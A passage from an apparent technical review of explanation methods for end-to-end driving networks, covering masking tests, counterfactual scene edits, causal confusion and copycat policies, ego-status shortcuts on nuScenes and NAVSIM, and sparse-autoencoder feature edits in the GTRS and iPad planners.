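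The remedy is to blank regions in groups. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since eight regions have 255 combinations, but testing pairs adds only 28 runs to the original eight. A quicker check is to blank all the discarded regions together. If the steering stays the same, the network did not need any of them while the kept regions were visible. If it changes, the engineer can restore them one by one to find which mattered. Kim and Canny report no such check.

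Another option is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit among the regions. It adds the regions back to a blank frame in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. In the example, the first marking added changes the steering by 4 degrees and the second changes it by 0, so each averages 2 degrees. This correctly shows that both markings matter, but not that either would have been enough on its own.

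Perturbation methods can find regions to mask without using an attention map. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) used one in *Interpretable Self-Attention Temporal Reasoning for Driving Behavior Understanding* to examine networks that classify driving behaviour from video. Methods of this kind adjust the mask until the altered input gives the lowest possible score for the chosen behaviour. The mask can cover both lane markings at once, so redundancy is less of a problem. But the search also has more freedom, and may find a pattern that disrupts the network without covering anything the driving depends on.

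### When the output changes but the error does not

In their introduction, Kim and Canny describe a region's effect on the network's output, but the test in their method section measures the drop in prediction performance. The two can differ. Suppose the human driver steered 3 degrees and the network predicts 2. If blanking a region moves the prediction to 4, the error is still 1 degree, so the filter discards the region even though removing it doubled the predicted steering angle.

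In general, if the network's prediction is too low by e degrees, blanking a region can raise it by up to 2e without increasing the error. On the Comma.ai data, the best network's average error was 2.44 degrees. At that error, blanking a region could change the steering by as much as 4.88 degrees in the right direction, and the region would still fail the test.

The test is least useful for debugging. If a smear on the windscreen makes the model steer wrongly, masking the smear improves the prediction, so the filter removes the smear from the map, and an engineer trying to explain the mistake would not see its cause there.

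It is better to measure the change in the output directly:

D(c) = |û(x_c) − û(x)|.

In the example this is 2 degrees, and it is also large for the smear. The sign is worth keeping because it shows which way the region pushed the car. This measure also works on the road, which matters because Kim and Canny describe their explanations as real-time. The error can't be calculated while the network is driving, because there is no human steering angle to compare with.

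D(c) still needs a threshold. A reasonable way to set it is to blank patches of the same size and shape in parts of the frame that receive little attention, and keep only the regions that change the steering more than, say, 95% of those patches do. The patches would also serve as the control that the original experiment lacks.

### When the network reacts to the patch

Blanking a region replaces its contents with something else. Kim and Canny converted their frames to HSV, a format that stores hue, saturation and brightness. Setting all three to zero makes the region black, so the network receives a road scene with a black polygon in it. Its training images contained no such shape.

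Suppose a bush beside a straight road has no effect on the network's steering, which is 0 degrees. These invented values show how the network might steer when an engineer fills the same hull in different ways.

| What fills the hull | Steering (degrees) |
|---|---|
| The original bush | 0 |
| Black | −3.0 |
| Grey | −1.2 |
| A blurred version of the bush | −0.2 |
| Realistic grass | 0 |

When the bush is masked with black, the network responds to the black patch itself, perhaps because the patch's sharp lower edge resembles the underside of a car. This makes the bush appear to matter a great deal. Measuring output instead of error doesn't solve the problem, since the patch does change the output.

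In this case the filter keeps regions that don't matter, whereas redundancy causes it to discard regions that do. The published percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which without further experiments.

Grey or blurred patches are usually less abrupt than black ones but still unlike anything on a road. A better remedy is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. Since many fillings are plausible, an engineer can average over several:

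D(c) = |û(x) − (1/K) Σₖ û(x_c,ₖ)|,

where x_c,ₖ is the frame with the k-th filling and K is the number of fillings.

Inpainting has its own bias, because it may restore what the mask removed. If the hull covers two metres of a lane marking, the most plausible filling is more lane marking, so the steering stays the same and the marking looks irrelevant. A hole in a row of parked cars may likewise be filled with another parked car. Researchers therefore need to inspect or specify the fillings before concluding that a region made no difference.

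The problem hardly arises for networks that don't take camera images. When Kim and Bansal deleted vehicles from their planner's overhead drawings, there was no hole to fill because the result was an ordinary drawing of an emptier road.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Masking can also be used to grade a whole saliency map. A deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the output at each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

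Deletion = ∫₀¹ s(x₋ₚ) dp,

where x₋ₚ is the image without its top-ranked fraction p of pixels and s is the output, usually the score an image classifier gives to its chosen category. A low value is good, because it means that removing the supposedly important pixels quickly destroyed the prediction. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and there a high value is good. The blurring test that Binder and colleagues used to compare saliency methods was a form of deletion.

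These scores replace judgement by eye with a number and don't require a threshold, but they inherit the faults of masking. For example, redundancy affects them. In the case of the network with two lane markings, suppose the scene also contains a tree that the network ignores. Map A ranks the left marking first, then the right marking, then the tree. Map B wrongly ranks the tree above the right marking.

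| | Steering after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Deletion, map B | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.33 |
| Insertion, map A | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 3.33 |
| Insertion, map B | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 3.33 |

The deletion score correctly favours map A. The insertion score is the same for both maps because the left marking alone restores the full steering angle, so regions inserted after it don't change the score.

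Unfamiliar images are a bigger problem here than in causal filtering because most of the curve comes from frames with large parts missing. The curve may largely reflect how the network responds to blank areas, and changing the fill from black to blur can reverse the ranking of two maps. A map that scatters its top-ranked pixels across the frame can also get a good deletion score. Removing those pixels produces speckle, which may disrupt the network's output sooner than removing a whole car would, even if the pixels don't explain the steering.

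Masking leaves gaps that the network did not see in training, so researchers sometimes retrain it on images with the top-ranked pixels removed. If accuracy falls, those pixels held information needed for the task. But the retrained network may have learned to use cues that the original ignored, so the result is better evidence about the data than about why the original network steered as it did.

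The scores also depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so they can't distinguish a map that gives one region nearly all the importance from one that ranks the regions the same way but rates them almost equally. And if a steering network outputs zero both for a straight road and for a blank frame, as it may, the curve can stay flat for every map, and the test can't compare them.

### Editing the scene

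Removing an object shows whether the network's output depends on it, but not which of its properties matter. If removing a traffic light from the image would make a stopped car drive on, the car may have stopped because the light was red or just because a light was present. Telling these apart requires changing only the light's colour.

The simplest scene edits only remove objects. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues that looks for risk objects, which are objects whose removal changes the driving decision from "Stop" to "Go". More recent methods use generative models to make changes that can't be made by masking part of the image.

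Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, generate counterfactual images, as *SAFE-RL* does for policies learned from reward. Their method first labels every pixel of the photograph with a category such as road, car or traffic light, which gives a layout S. An encoder then produces a list of numbers z_c that describes the appearance of each category c, and a generator G can rebuild the photograph from the layout and these lists. The method searches for new lists that minimise

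L_decision(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖².

Here M is the network being explained, y is the decision the engineer wants it to switch to, and z_c⁰ are the original lists. The first term is large until the network switches, and the second keeps the edited scene close to the original. The engineer can also restrict the search to certain categories, for example to find how the traffic lights alone would have to change.

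Jacob and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies whether a car may move forward or has to stop or slow down. According to the supplement to *STEEX*, the edits that changed "move forward" to "stop" faded green traffic lights and switched on the brake lights of cars ahead. They also slightly altered the texture of the road. The network may have learned a false cue, or the change may be a side effect, since the search can make small changes anywhere. Repeating the search with only the road allowed to change would be a first step toward telling which.

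*STEEX* keeps the layout fixed, so it cannot test the effect of position. It also has only one appearance list per category, so it can't change one car's appearance without changing the other cars. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions by describing a scene as 40 blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a separate list for its appearance. The search can move an object, change its appearance, or shrink it until it vanishes.

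*STEEX* and *OCTET* also measure the size of an edit differently. *STEEX* squares the changes, so changing one number by 4 counts as 16, while changing four numbers by 1 each counts as only 4. This favours small changes all over the scene. *OCTET* adds up the absolute changes, so both edits count as 4 and spreading out the changes has no advantage. Its edits therefore tend to involve fewer objects, which makes them easier to interpret.

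In one example, a network predicted that the car could go left. *OCTET* reversed this decision by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When Zemni and colleagues restricted the search, either shifting a yellow car to the left or painting a double line on the road was enough to reverse it. Since several different edits can each change the decision, none of them is the full reason for it. In a user study, Zemni and colleagues found that such images helped people anticipate a network's failures and find its biases.

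Both methods use a generator to avoid adversarial examples, which are changes too faint to notice that still reverse the decision. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They think the two differ in whether the change means something to a person. A generator makes meaningful changes more likely but doesn't guarantee them. An edited scene may show a brake light coming on but also contain a faint pattern that actually changed the output. Producing the same visible edit with a different generator and checking that the decision still changes would help rule this out.

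Both methods explained classifiers that judge which actions are allowed, not networks that control a car, but in principle the search works for any network with usable gradients. For steering, an engineer could replace the first term with (û − u*)², where u* is a chosen angle, and find what would have to change for the car to steer 5 degrees further left. Because the network receives a rebuilt scene instead of the camera frame, the engineer has to check that it gives the same output for both before editing the scene. *OCTET* includes a term that encourages the two outputs to match.

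Later methods have mostly improved the images. *SAFE* (2023), which uses saliency maps to guide the edits, reports scores 53% better than those published for *STEEX* and *OCTET* on similarity to the original scene, and 55% better on realism. These scores measure picture quality and don't show whether a person who studies the edits can predict what the network will do. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, which deals with vision models in general, argues that existing methods often change several things at once, so it is unclear which change altered the prediction. It proposes editing separate objects, or parts of objects, with a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise.

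*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a simpler approach to test a driving model's inner features. An object detector lists what is in the front camera image, and a vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed list of ten, such as turning a green light red, adding a pedestrian or moving a stop sign. A diffusion model then draws the edit. The pipeline skips any scene where no edit on the list applies.

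This pipeline chooses the edit without using the driving model's gradients, so it doesn't search for patterns that happen to fool the model. The edit is also easy to describe, and a person could have proposed it as a hypothesis in advance. However, the pipeline can only test cues that someone put on the list. The list contains no lane markings, parked cars or road texture, so the pipeline would not detect that a network steers by any of these.

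## Driving by shortcuts, and what attention maps miss

A masking test can show what changes a network's output, but not whether a driver should respond to it. The word "cause" can mean either something that changes the output or something a driver should respond to. If a network brakes whenever a light on its dashboard comes on, covering the light changes the braking. The light is therefore a cause of the network's output, even though a driver shouldn't brake for it.

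Judging what a driving network should respond to requires a standard from outside it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) takes its standard from physics and geometry. Its method checks a trained planner without changing the weights, and doesn't accept an influence as legitimate just because it correlates with the right action in the data.

Imitation learning has no such standard, so it can lead to causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a signal that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it.

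### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two hypothetical driving networks with the same design and the same training recordings. The first network's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second network's images have the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but the first learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until something else applies the brake, so the first network fails to brake for a pedestrian and drives worse than the second, despite having more information.

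More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem. In every recording, a human driver brakes and the light follows, so the network also does well on recordings it has never seen. The problem appears only when the network itself drives, because the light then no longer follows a human's braking.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games, including Enduro. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations, but gave one policy in each pair the previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the other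 policy, but also a lower game score.

The researchers added those cues deliberately, but the same pattern appears without them. De Haan and colleagues cite driving networks that Dequan Wang and colleagues trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's past positions as input. The network with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, but the one without them drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions (3.4 against 6.5).

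Statistics on the recordings also could not distinguish the inputs that caused the expert's actions from those that only correlated with them. In one control task, the two inputs that determined the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, while the previous action, which had been deliberately added to the input, carried 0.65 bits. Controlling for the preceding state and action reduced all three values to below 0.03 bits.

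The proposed remedy therefore uses interventions. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs:

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G),

where G is a list of ones and zeros that switches each input on or off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. The network then plays with different subsets, and a linear model estimates from the scores which inputs help. Alternatively, an expert says what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most.

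After tens of episodes in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the version that learns from scores performed nearly as well as a policy without the planted cue. GAIL, another imitation method that practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes. DAgger, which asks an expert to label the situations the learner gets into, needed tens of thousands of answers to do well. In the Atari games, learning from scores worked, but learning from the expert's answers did not. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the planted number.

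De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in simple artificial settings. It also requires first splitting an image into separate factors, which is much harder for a street than for Pong, and letting bad policies act, which would cause crashes on a road. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the starting state, so they need neither scores nor expert answers, but they too tested simple control systems.

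In the dashboard example, a faithful map of the network would highlight the dashboard light, so an engineer who knew what the light does could spot the problem. Kim and Canny's causal filtering would keep the highlight, because masking the light worsens the network's predictions on recordings. A better test is to switch the light on in a frame of an empty road and compare the network with a human driver. If the network brakes and the human doesn't, the light affects the network's output but isn't a reason to brake.

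### Copying the last action

Often the misleading signal is the car's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. A policy that receives several past frames can infer the car's last action from the movement between them. Human drivers seldom change their action from one frame to the next, so repeating it is nearly always right. In one example, a car waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the last action is wrong in only one frame of the recording, but on the road it never sets off.

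The same thing happens with steering. In this invented recording, a car travels at 10 metres per second and its camera records ten frames per second. The human driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees per frame when entering and leaving a bend. The copycat repeats the previous angle.

| Part of the road | Frames | Human's angle | Copycat's error on the recording | Copycat's angle when it drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
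| Straight | 100 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Entering the bend | 12 | 2° to 24° | 2° | 0° |
| In the bend | 50 | 24° | 0° | 0° |
| Leaving the bend | 12 | 22° to 0° | 2° | off the road |
| Straight | 66 | 0° | 0° | off the road |

The errors on the recording add up to 48 degrees over 240 frames, so the mean absolute error is 0.2 degrees. A network that steered by the road but was off by 1 degree in every frame would have an error five times as large.

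On the recording, the copycat can always copy the human's last steering angle, but when it drives, it can copy only its own. That angle is zero, so the car keeps going straight. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that goes straight for d metres ends up about d²/200 metres from its proper path. At 10 metres per second, that is 0.5 metres after one second, 2 metres after two seconds and 4.5 metres after three.

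Wen and colleagues looked for copycats among policies trained to control six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its own earlier actions, they should be easier to predict than the expert's. For all six robots, the prediction errors were between three and nearly forty times smaller for the policy than for the expert. The policies whose actions were most predictable compared with the expert's also tended to earn the least reward, and some of the policies never started moving.

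Their remedy adds an opponent network during training. The policy's encoder turns recent observations into features, the opponent learns to predict the previous action from these features, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one, so the opponent also receives the correct next action. Training then doesn't reward the encoder for removing information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the features can carry.

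For Hopper, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. With the opponent but without the further penalty, the reward was 683, even though that policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times the ordinary policy's. Choosing whichever of these two policies had the lower error on recordings would have meant choosing the worse one. However, these policies received joint positions instead of images, and Wen and colleagues report that the improvement with images was not yet significant.

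A copycat driving network, which tends to repeat its last steering command, could use lane markings to infer how the car has just turned rather than where the road goes. The markings are among the best evidence of the last turn because they shift between frames as the car turns. A faithful attention map would therefore highlight them, and masking them would change the steering. The map could look excellent without revealing that the network was using the markings as a shortcut.

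An engineer can expose a copycat by keeping the current frame and replacing the earlier ones. In the bend example, the current frame would show the start of the bend, and the earlier frames would come from a car already turning at 10 degrees. A network that steers by the road should change its angle only a little, while a copycat will output about 10 degrees. Letting the network drive also exposes a copycat, as long as the test includes a bend.

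### Planning without a camera

Many planners receive the car's speed and acceleration directly, so they don't have to infer its motion from images. Researchers call these values the ego status. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner can perform using only these values. NuScenes is a public dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and planners tested on it predict the car's path over the next three seconds.

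Zhai and colleagues' network, AD-MLP, uses no camera or lidar data. Its input is 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that uses cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but the researchers note that the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 test samples.

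With only the past positions and headings, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The last improvement is suspect because the command was taken from later in the recording. It was "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres sideways within the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues describe their network as a toy that could not drive on a real road, and blame the test for its good score.

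In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions as well, since a human driver had produced them. They also measured how often the planned path hits a kerb, and altered VAD's inputs.

| | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
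| Network with ego status and command only | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with the speed input halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |

About 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, which explains why such simple rules do well. The kerb measure separates them more clearly from camera-based planners, but a planner can score better on it by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, the planned car hardly moved and hit fewer kerbs than before.

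In the most important test, VAD was given blank images and could no longer detect anything, yet its path moved only 9 centimetres further from the human's on average. The effect of halving the speed is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any sensible planner would plan a shorter path at a lower speed. The 9-centimetre average understates how much the cameras contribute. With blank images, collisions and kerb hits both rose by half or more, so VAD did use its images in some scenes, perhaps mostly at turns.

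### A sensible map of an input that hardly matters

An attention map can look the same whether the image decides the plan or barely affects it. Suppose a planner computes the distance the car will cover in the next two seconds as

d = 2v + 0.1s,

where v is the speed in metres per second and s is a score between 0 and 1 from the attended image features. At 10 metres per second, the speed contributes 20 metres and the image at most 0.1. The attention weights still sum to one. If the network puts 70% of them on the lane ahead and 20% on the next car, the map shows a driver watching the road. Replacing 0.1 with 10 would make the image a hundred times more influential without changing the map.

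Other saliency maps have the same weakness if they rescale their values before display, as VisualBackProp does. Masking helps only if the engineer looks at the size of the effect. If covering the lane moves the plan by 5 centimetres and covering a patch of sky doesn't move it at all, the lane will seem important relative to other patches, even though its effect is small. The more important comparison is between the effect of the whole image on the plan and the effect of the speed.

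A network's inner values may reveal the shortcut. Li and colleagues built a simple planner with and without ego status and displayed its feature maps, which represent the scene from above. Without ego status, the activity was mostly ahead of the car. With it, the activity was close around the car and often behind it, and they suspect that the network had learned almost nothing useful from the images. This evidence is only suggestive, because they show just a few example scenes.

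Swapping inputs between recordings is a more direct test. An engineer can keep the images from a car approaching a stopped queue and replace its speed history with one from a car that was already braking. If the plan changes from driving on to stopping, the decision depended on the speed history rather than the queue. The swapped history has to be plausible for the scene, because images from a stationary car paired with a speed of 100 km/h are as unlike the training data as a black patch on the road. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* recombines images, route instructions and histories in this way, and attributes 14.3% of the variation in its planner's internal features to the image alone.

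### Changing the networks and the tests

One way to discourage the shortcut is to make the ego status unreliable during training. Waymo's ChauffeurNet randomly drops the car's past motion, as *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes, and a planner called PlanTF masks the ego state. Random dropping has had mixed results. It helped in both of de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, though less than their own method, and in only one of their three Atari games. It did poorly on all six of Wen and colleagues' robots, where the policy inferred the previous action from many inputs, so training could not remove it by dropping a single one.

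In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute the reliance on ego status to network designs that mix it into the picture of the scene early. Their planner has one branch that builds this picture without ego status and another that uses it, and a final module combines the two branches' plans. They report much less reliance on ego status. The separation makes that reliance easier to check, but the final module could still favour the branch that uses ego status. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner and adds a module that adjusts its internal values for typical driving contexts, so that a habit from one context has less influence in another.

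Benchmark designers have made the shortcut less effective. *NAVSIM* (2024) excludes every scene in which a car that kept its speed and heading would score above 80%, as well as scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, often because of faulty labels. This filtering cut the constant-speed rule's score from 79% to 22% and raised the human score from 91% to 95%. Part of the rule's drop is automatic, since the filter removes the scenes it solves, but networks without cameras could also no longer keep up with those that had them.

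NAVSIM also takes its navigation command from the map of lanes instead of the human's future path, and no longer scores a plan by its distance from that path. The score for each scene is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC falls to zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the safety margin to other vehicles, and C comfort. A plan that runs off the road therefore scores zero, even if it stays within a metre of the human driver's path.

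A copycat can still do better in this test than on the road. The planner sees each scene once and commits to four seconds of driving, so it starts from a human driver's history rather than its own. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model that uses language, points out that the planner's errors also can't build up from one decision to the next. Errors can build up in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM alongside NAVSIM.

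*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving. Closed-loop testing can show that a planner fails without showing why. A car may miss a bend because the planner repeated its last action, relied on its speed or misread the road. Replaying the moments before the failure, once with the images swapped and once with the motion history swapped, would show which input the plan depended on.

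## Finding and editing the features inside a driving model

To find out what a planner recognises in a camera image, researchers look for features inside the network that each stand for one thing, then change those features and see how this affects the plan. Swapping the planner's inputs can show that its plan depended on the image, and a saliency map can show which part mattered, but neither shows what the planner recognised there.

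*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation of a vision model to be understandable to people, testable through controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour.

### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron, meaning one of the values in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things, as the cells of an LSTM do, so examining single neurons is an unreliable way to find features. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network learns more features than a layer has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

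Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network has to record three things. It could give each one a direction:

car ahead = (1, 0), red light = (0.6, 0.8), pedestrian = (−0.6, 0.8).

A red light of strength 2 then sets the neurons to (1.2, 1.6). A value of 1.2 in the first neuron could mean a red light or a weaker signal for a car ahead, and 1.6 in the second could mean a red light or a pedestrian. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but the two values together identify the red light.

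A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's values as a few active features from a learned set:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx)), x̂ = Dz.

x is the list of values in the layer, and the weights W give every feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result z is the code. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and D to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, while the driving model's own weights stay fixed. Training uses no labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

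In the example, let D hold the three directions, let W multiply x by each of them, and let k be 1.

| Scene | Neurons x | Scores (car, light, pedestrian) | Code z | Rebuilt x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 1.2, −1.2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red light at strength 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 2, 0.56 | (0, 2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Car ahead at 2 and red light at 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6, 2.2, −0.92 | (2.6, 0, 0) | (2.6, 0) |

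In the first two scenes, TopK removes the scores that arise only because the directions overlap, and the code is correct. In the third, two features are present but TopK keeps only one, so the rebuilt values keep 91% of the squared size of x but lose the red light completely. Real autoencoders keep dozens of features active at once, but they can still drop a faint or rare one.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied networks that use past positions, maps and traffic-light states, but no camera, to forecast how road users will move. They found directions in the hidden values for speed, acceleration and turning, and adding these directions while a network ran changed its forecasts. Refining the directions with a sparse autoencoder made the forecasts change more nearly in proportion to the amount added. Two studies from 2026 apply sparse autoencoders to planners that drive from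 camera images.

### Reading the features of GTRS and iPad

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained autoencoders on two planners, GTRS and iPad. Both planners score each candidate path and choose the best. GTRS predicts each part of the NAVSIM score separately, such as progress, staying in the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. iPad focuses on the overall score.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the layer just before scoring, where each candidate path has its own list of values containing everything the planner uses to score it. The autoencoder therefore produces a separate code for each candidate, and an engineer can compare the path the planner chose with one it rejected.

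The number of features needed tuning because the autoencoder lost detail with too few, while too many spread the car's speed and acceleration across several features and made it more likely to learn individual scenes. For GTRS, an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at once, reproduced 99.5% of the layer's variation.

Motzkus and Bernhard name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. Feature 162, for instance, responds to yellow road markings at left turns. They also group features that behave alike. One group responds to junctions and lane markings, and another is involved in following other road users. Several features respond to a car ahead but differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. They accept that many features will never get a clear name.

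A feature can be active without affecting the choice of path. Layer-wise relevance propagation measures a feature's effect by dividing an output among the values that produced it. In one scene where GTRS drives straight on, feature 162 is highly active because the road also allows a left turn. Its relevance to the chosen path is negative, which makes sense because the feature is evidence for turning.

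Motzkus and Bernhard can also map one feature at a time by setting the relevance of all the others to zero and tracing the remaining relevance back to the camera image. In the same scene, features 191 and 170 both highlight the car ahead, but in different frames. GTRS receives frames from two moments side by side, so the two features seem to separate where the car is from where it was. An ordinary saliency map would only highlight the car in both frames.

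These maps can't show a feature that responds to lighting or weather, or one that depends on the car's speed instead of the image. The convolutional layers of GTRS also create artefacts that can brighten the centre of the map and hide the feature's signal.

Removing a whole input is cruder but gave a clearer result. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPad's rear camera, none of the features changed, and they could measure no gradient from the output to that camera. The planner had apparently learned to ignore everything behind the car. They suggest either leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the planner has to use it. Comparing iPad's paths with and without the camera should reveal the same thing without an autoencoder.

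### Which features affect which score

GTRS has separate scores, so Motzkus and Bernhard could ask which features drive each one. They call the result a circuit, a term for a small set of connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. For feature i and score f, they first estimate the effect as

aᵢ = (∂f/∂zᵢ)(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ),

where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value. If a feature stands at 4, its average is 1, and raising it by one unit lowers the score by 0.2, the estimate is −0.6. One backward pass gives the estimates for all features, but it treats the scoring as a straight line. For the features with the largest estimates, they therefore intervene. They set each feature to its average, run the scoring again and record the average size of the change:

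Iᵢ = mean of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ = z̄ᵢ)|.

They keep a link between a feature and a score if Iᵢ exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest value for that score.

The "car ahead" features influenced every score. Some of these links are easy to justify, because a car ahead limits how far the planner can go. When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for paths likely to hit the car ahead, the same features affected the collision scores much more strongly, as they should.

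The influence of feature 58, another "car ahead" feature, on the traffic-light score is harder to defend. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to the recordings, in which a car close in front often means a junction or traffic light is nearby. This looks like causal confusion inside the network, because the feature affects the score even though a car ahead is not the reason to stop at a light.

It's hard to judge how serious this is because the rule for keeping links compares each feature with the strongest one for the same score. Every score therefore keeps at least one link, even if all of them are weak. If the comparison covers only "car ahead" features, one of them will have a link to the traffic-light score. It would help to know the absolute size of the effect and to test the planner on scenes with a red light and no car in front, where it should do worse if it relies on this shortcut.

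The scores are also ambiguous, because a perfect traffic-light score can mean either that the planned path obeys a light or that the scene has no light. The highest-scoring scenes therefore include many roads without traffic lights, and the lowest scores are more informative. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners predict violations instead, so that a high value always means the network has detected something.

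### Suppressing three features

To switch off a feature, an engineer has to run the planner on the rebuilt values x̂ instead of the original x. This makes the planner perform worse even before any edit. The table gives the extended version of the NAVSIM score for GTRS.

| Version of GTRS | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Without the autoencoder | 0.524 |
| With the autoencoder, nothing edited | 0.496 |
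| With the autoencoder, three features set to zero | 0.593 |

Inserting the autoencoder lowered the planner's score by 0.028, and suppressing the features then raised it by 0.096. The edited planner therefore beat the original by 0.069 without retraining. Motzkus and Bernhard picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

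Most of the gain came from staying on the road. The score for keeping to the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.92 to 0.97. The progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, and the traffic-light score, already above 0.998, barely changed. In Motzkus and Bernhard's examples, the edited planner replaces fast, risky paths with slower ones that stay in the lane.

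This result is useful if it holds up, but the gain of 0.096 needs a control because disturbing this layer can evidently raise the score by itself. Changing only the size of a standard top-k autoencoder, with no feature suppressed, produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552. The version with 1,024 features scored 0.552 and beat the original planner, even though it rebuilt the layer slightly less accurately than the version with 256. The natural control is to suppress many random sets of three features and count how often the score rises by at least 0.096. Motzkus and Bernhard report no such test, and they do not state whether they chose their three features on the same scenes they used for scoring.

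The paper also never establishes what the three features represent. The edit made the planner more cautious, but an engineer still wouldn't know what in the scene had caused its reckless driving.

Inserting an autoencoder can do far more harm. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one policy, OpenVLA, an autoencoder in a middle layer reproduced 99.9% of the variation, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. With an autoencoder in the last layer, it fell to 35%. Another policy, π0.5, kept a success rate above 95% wherever they inserted an autoencoder. Jin and colleagues think OpenVLA's success rate falls because it chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can change the chosen step,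 and these errors build up as the robot moves.

Jin and colleagues avoid the cost by adding only the difference that an edit makes:

x′ = x + Dz′ − Dz,

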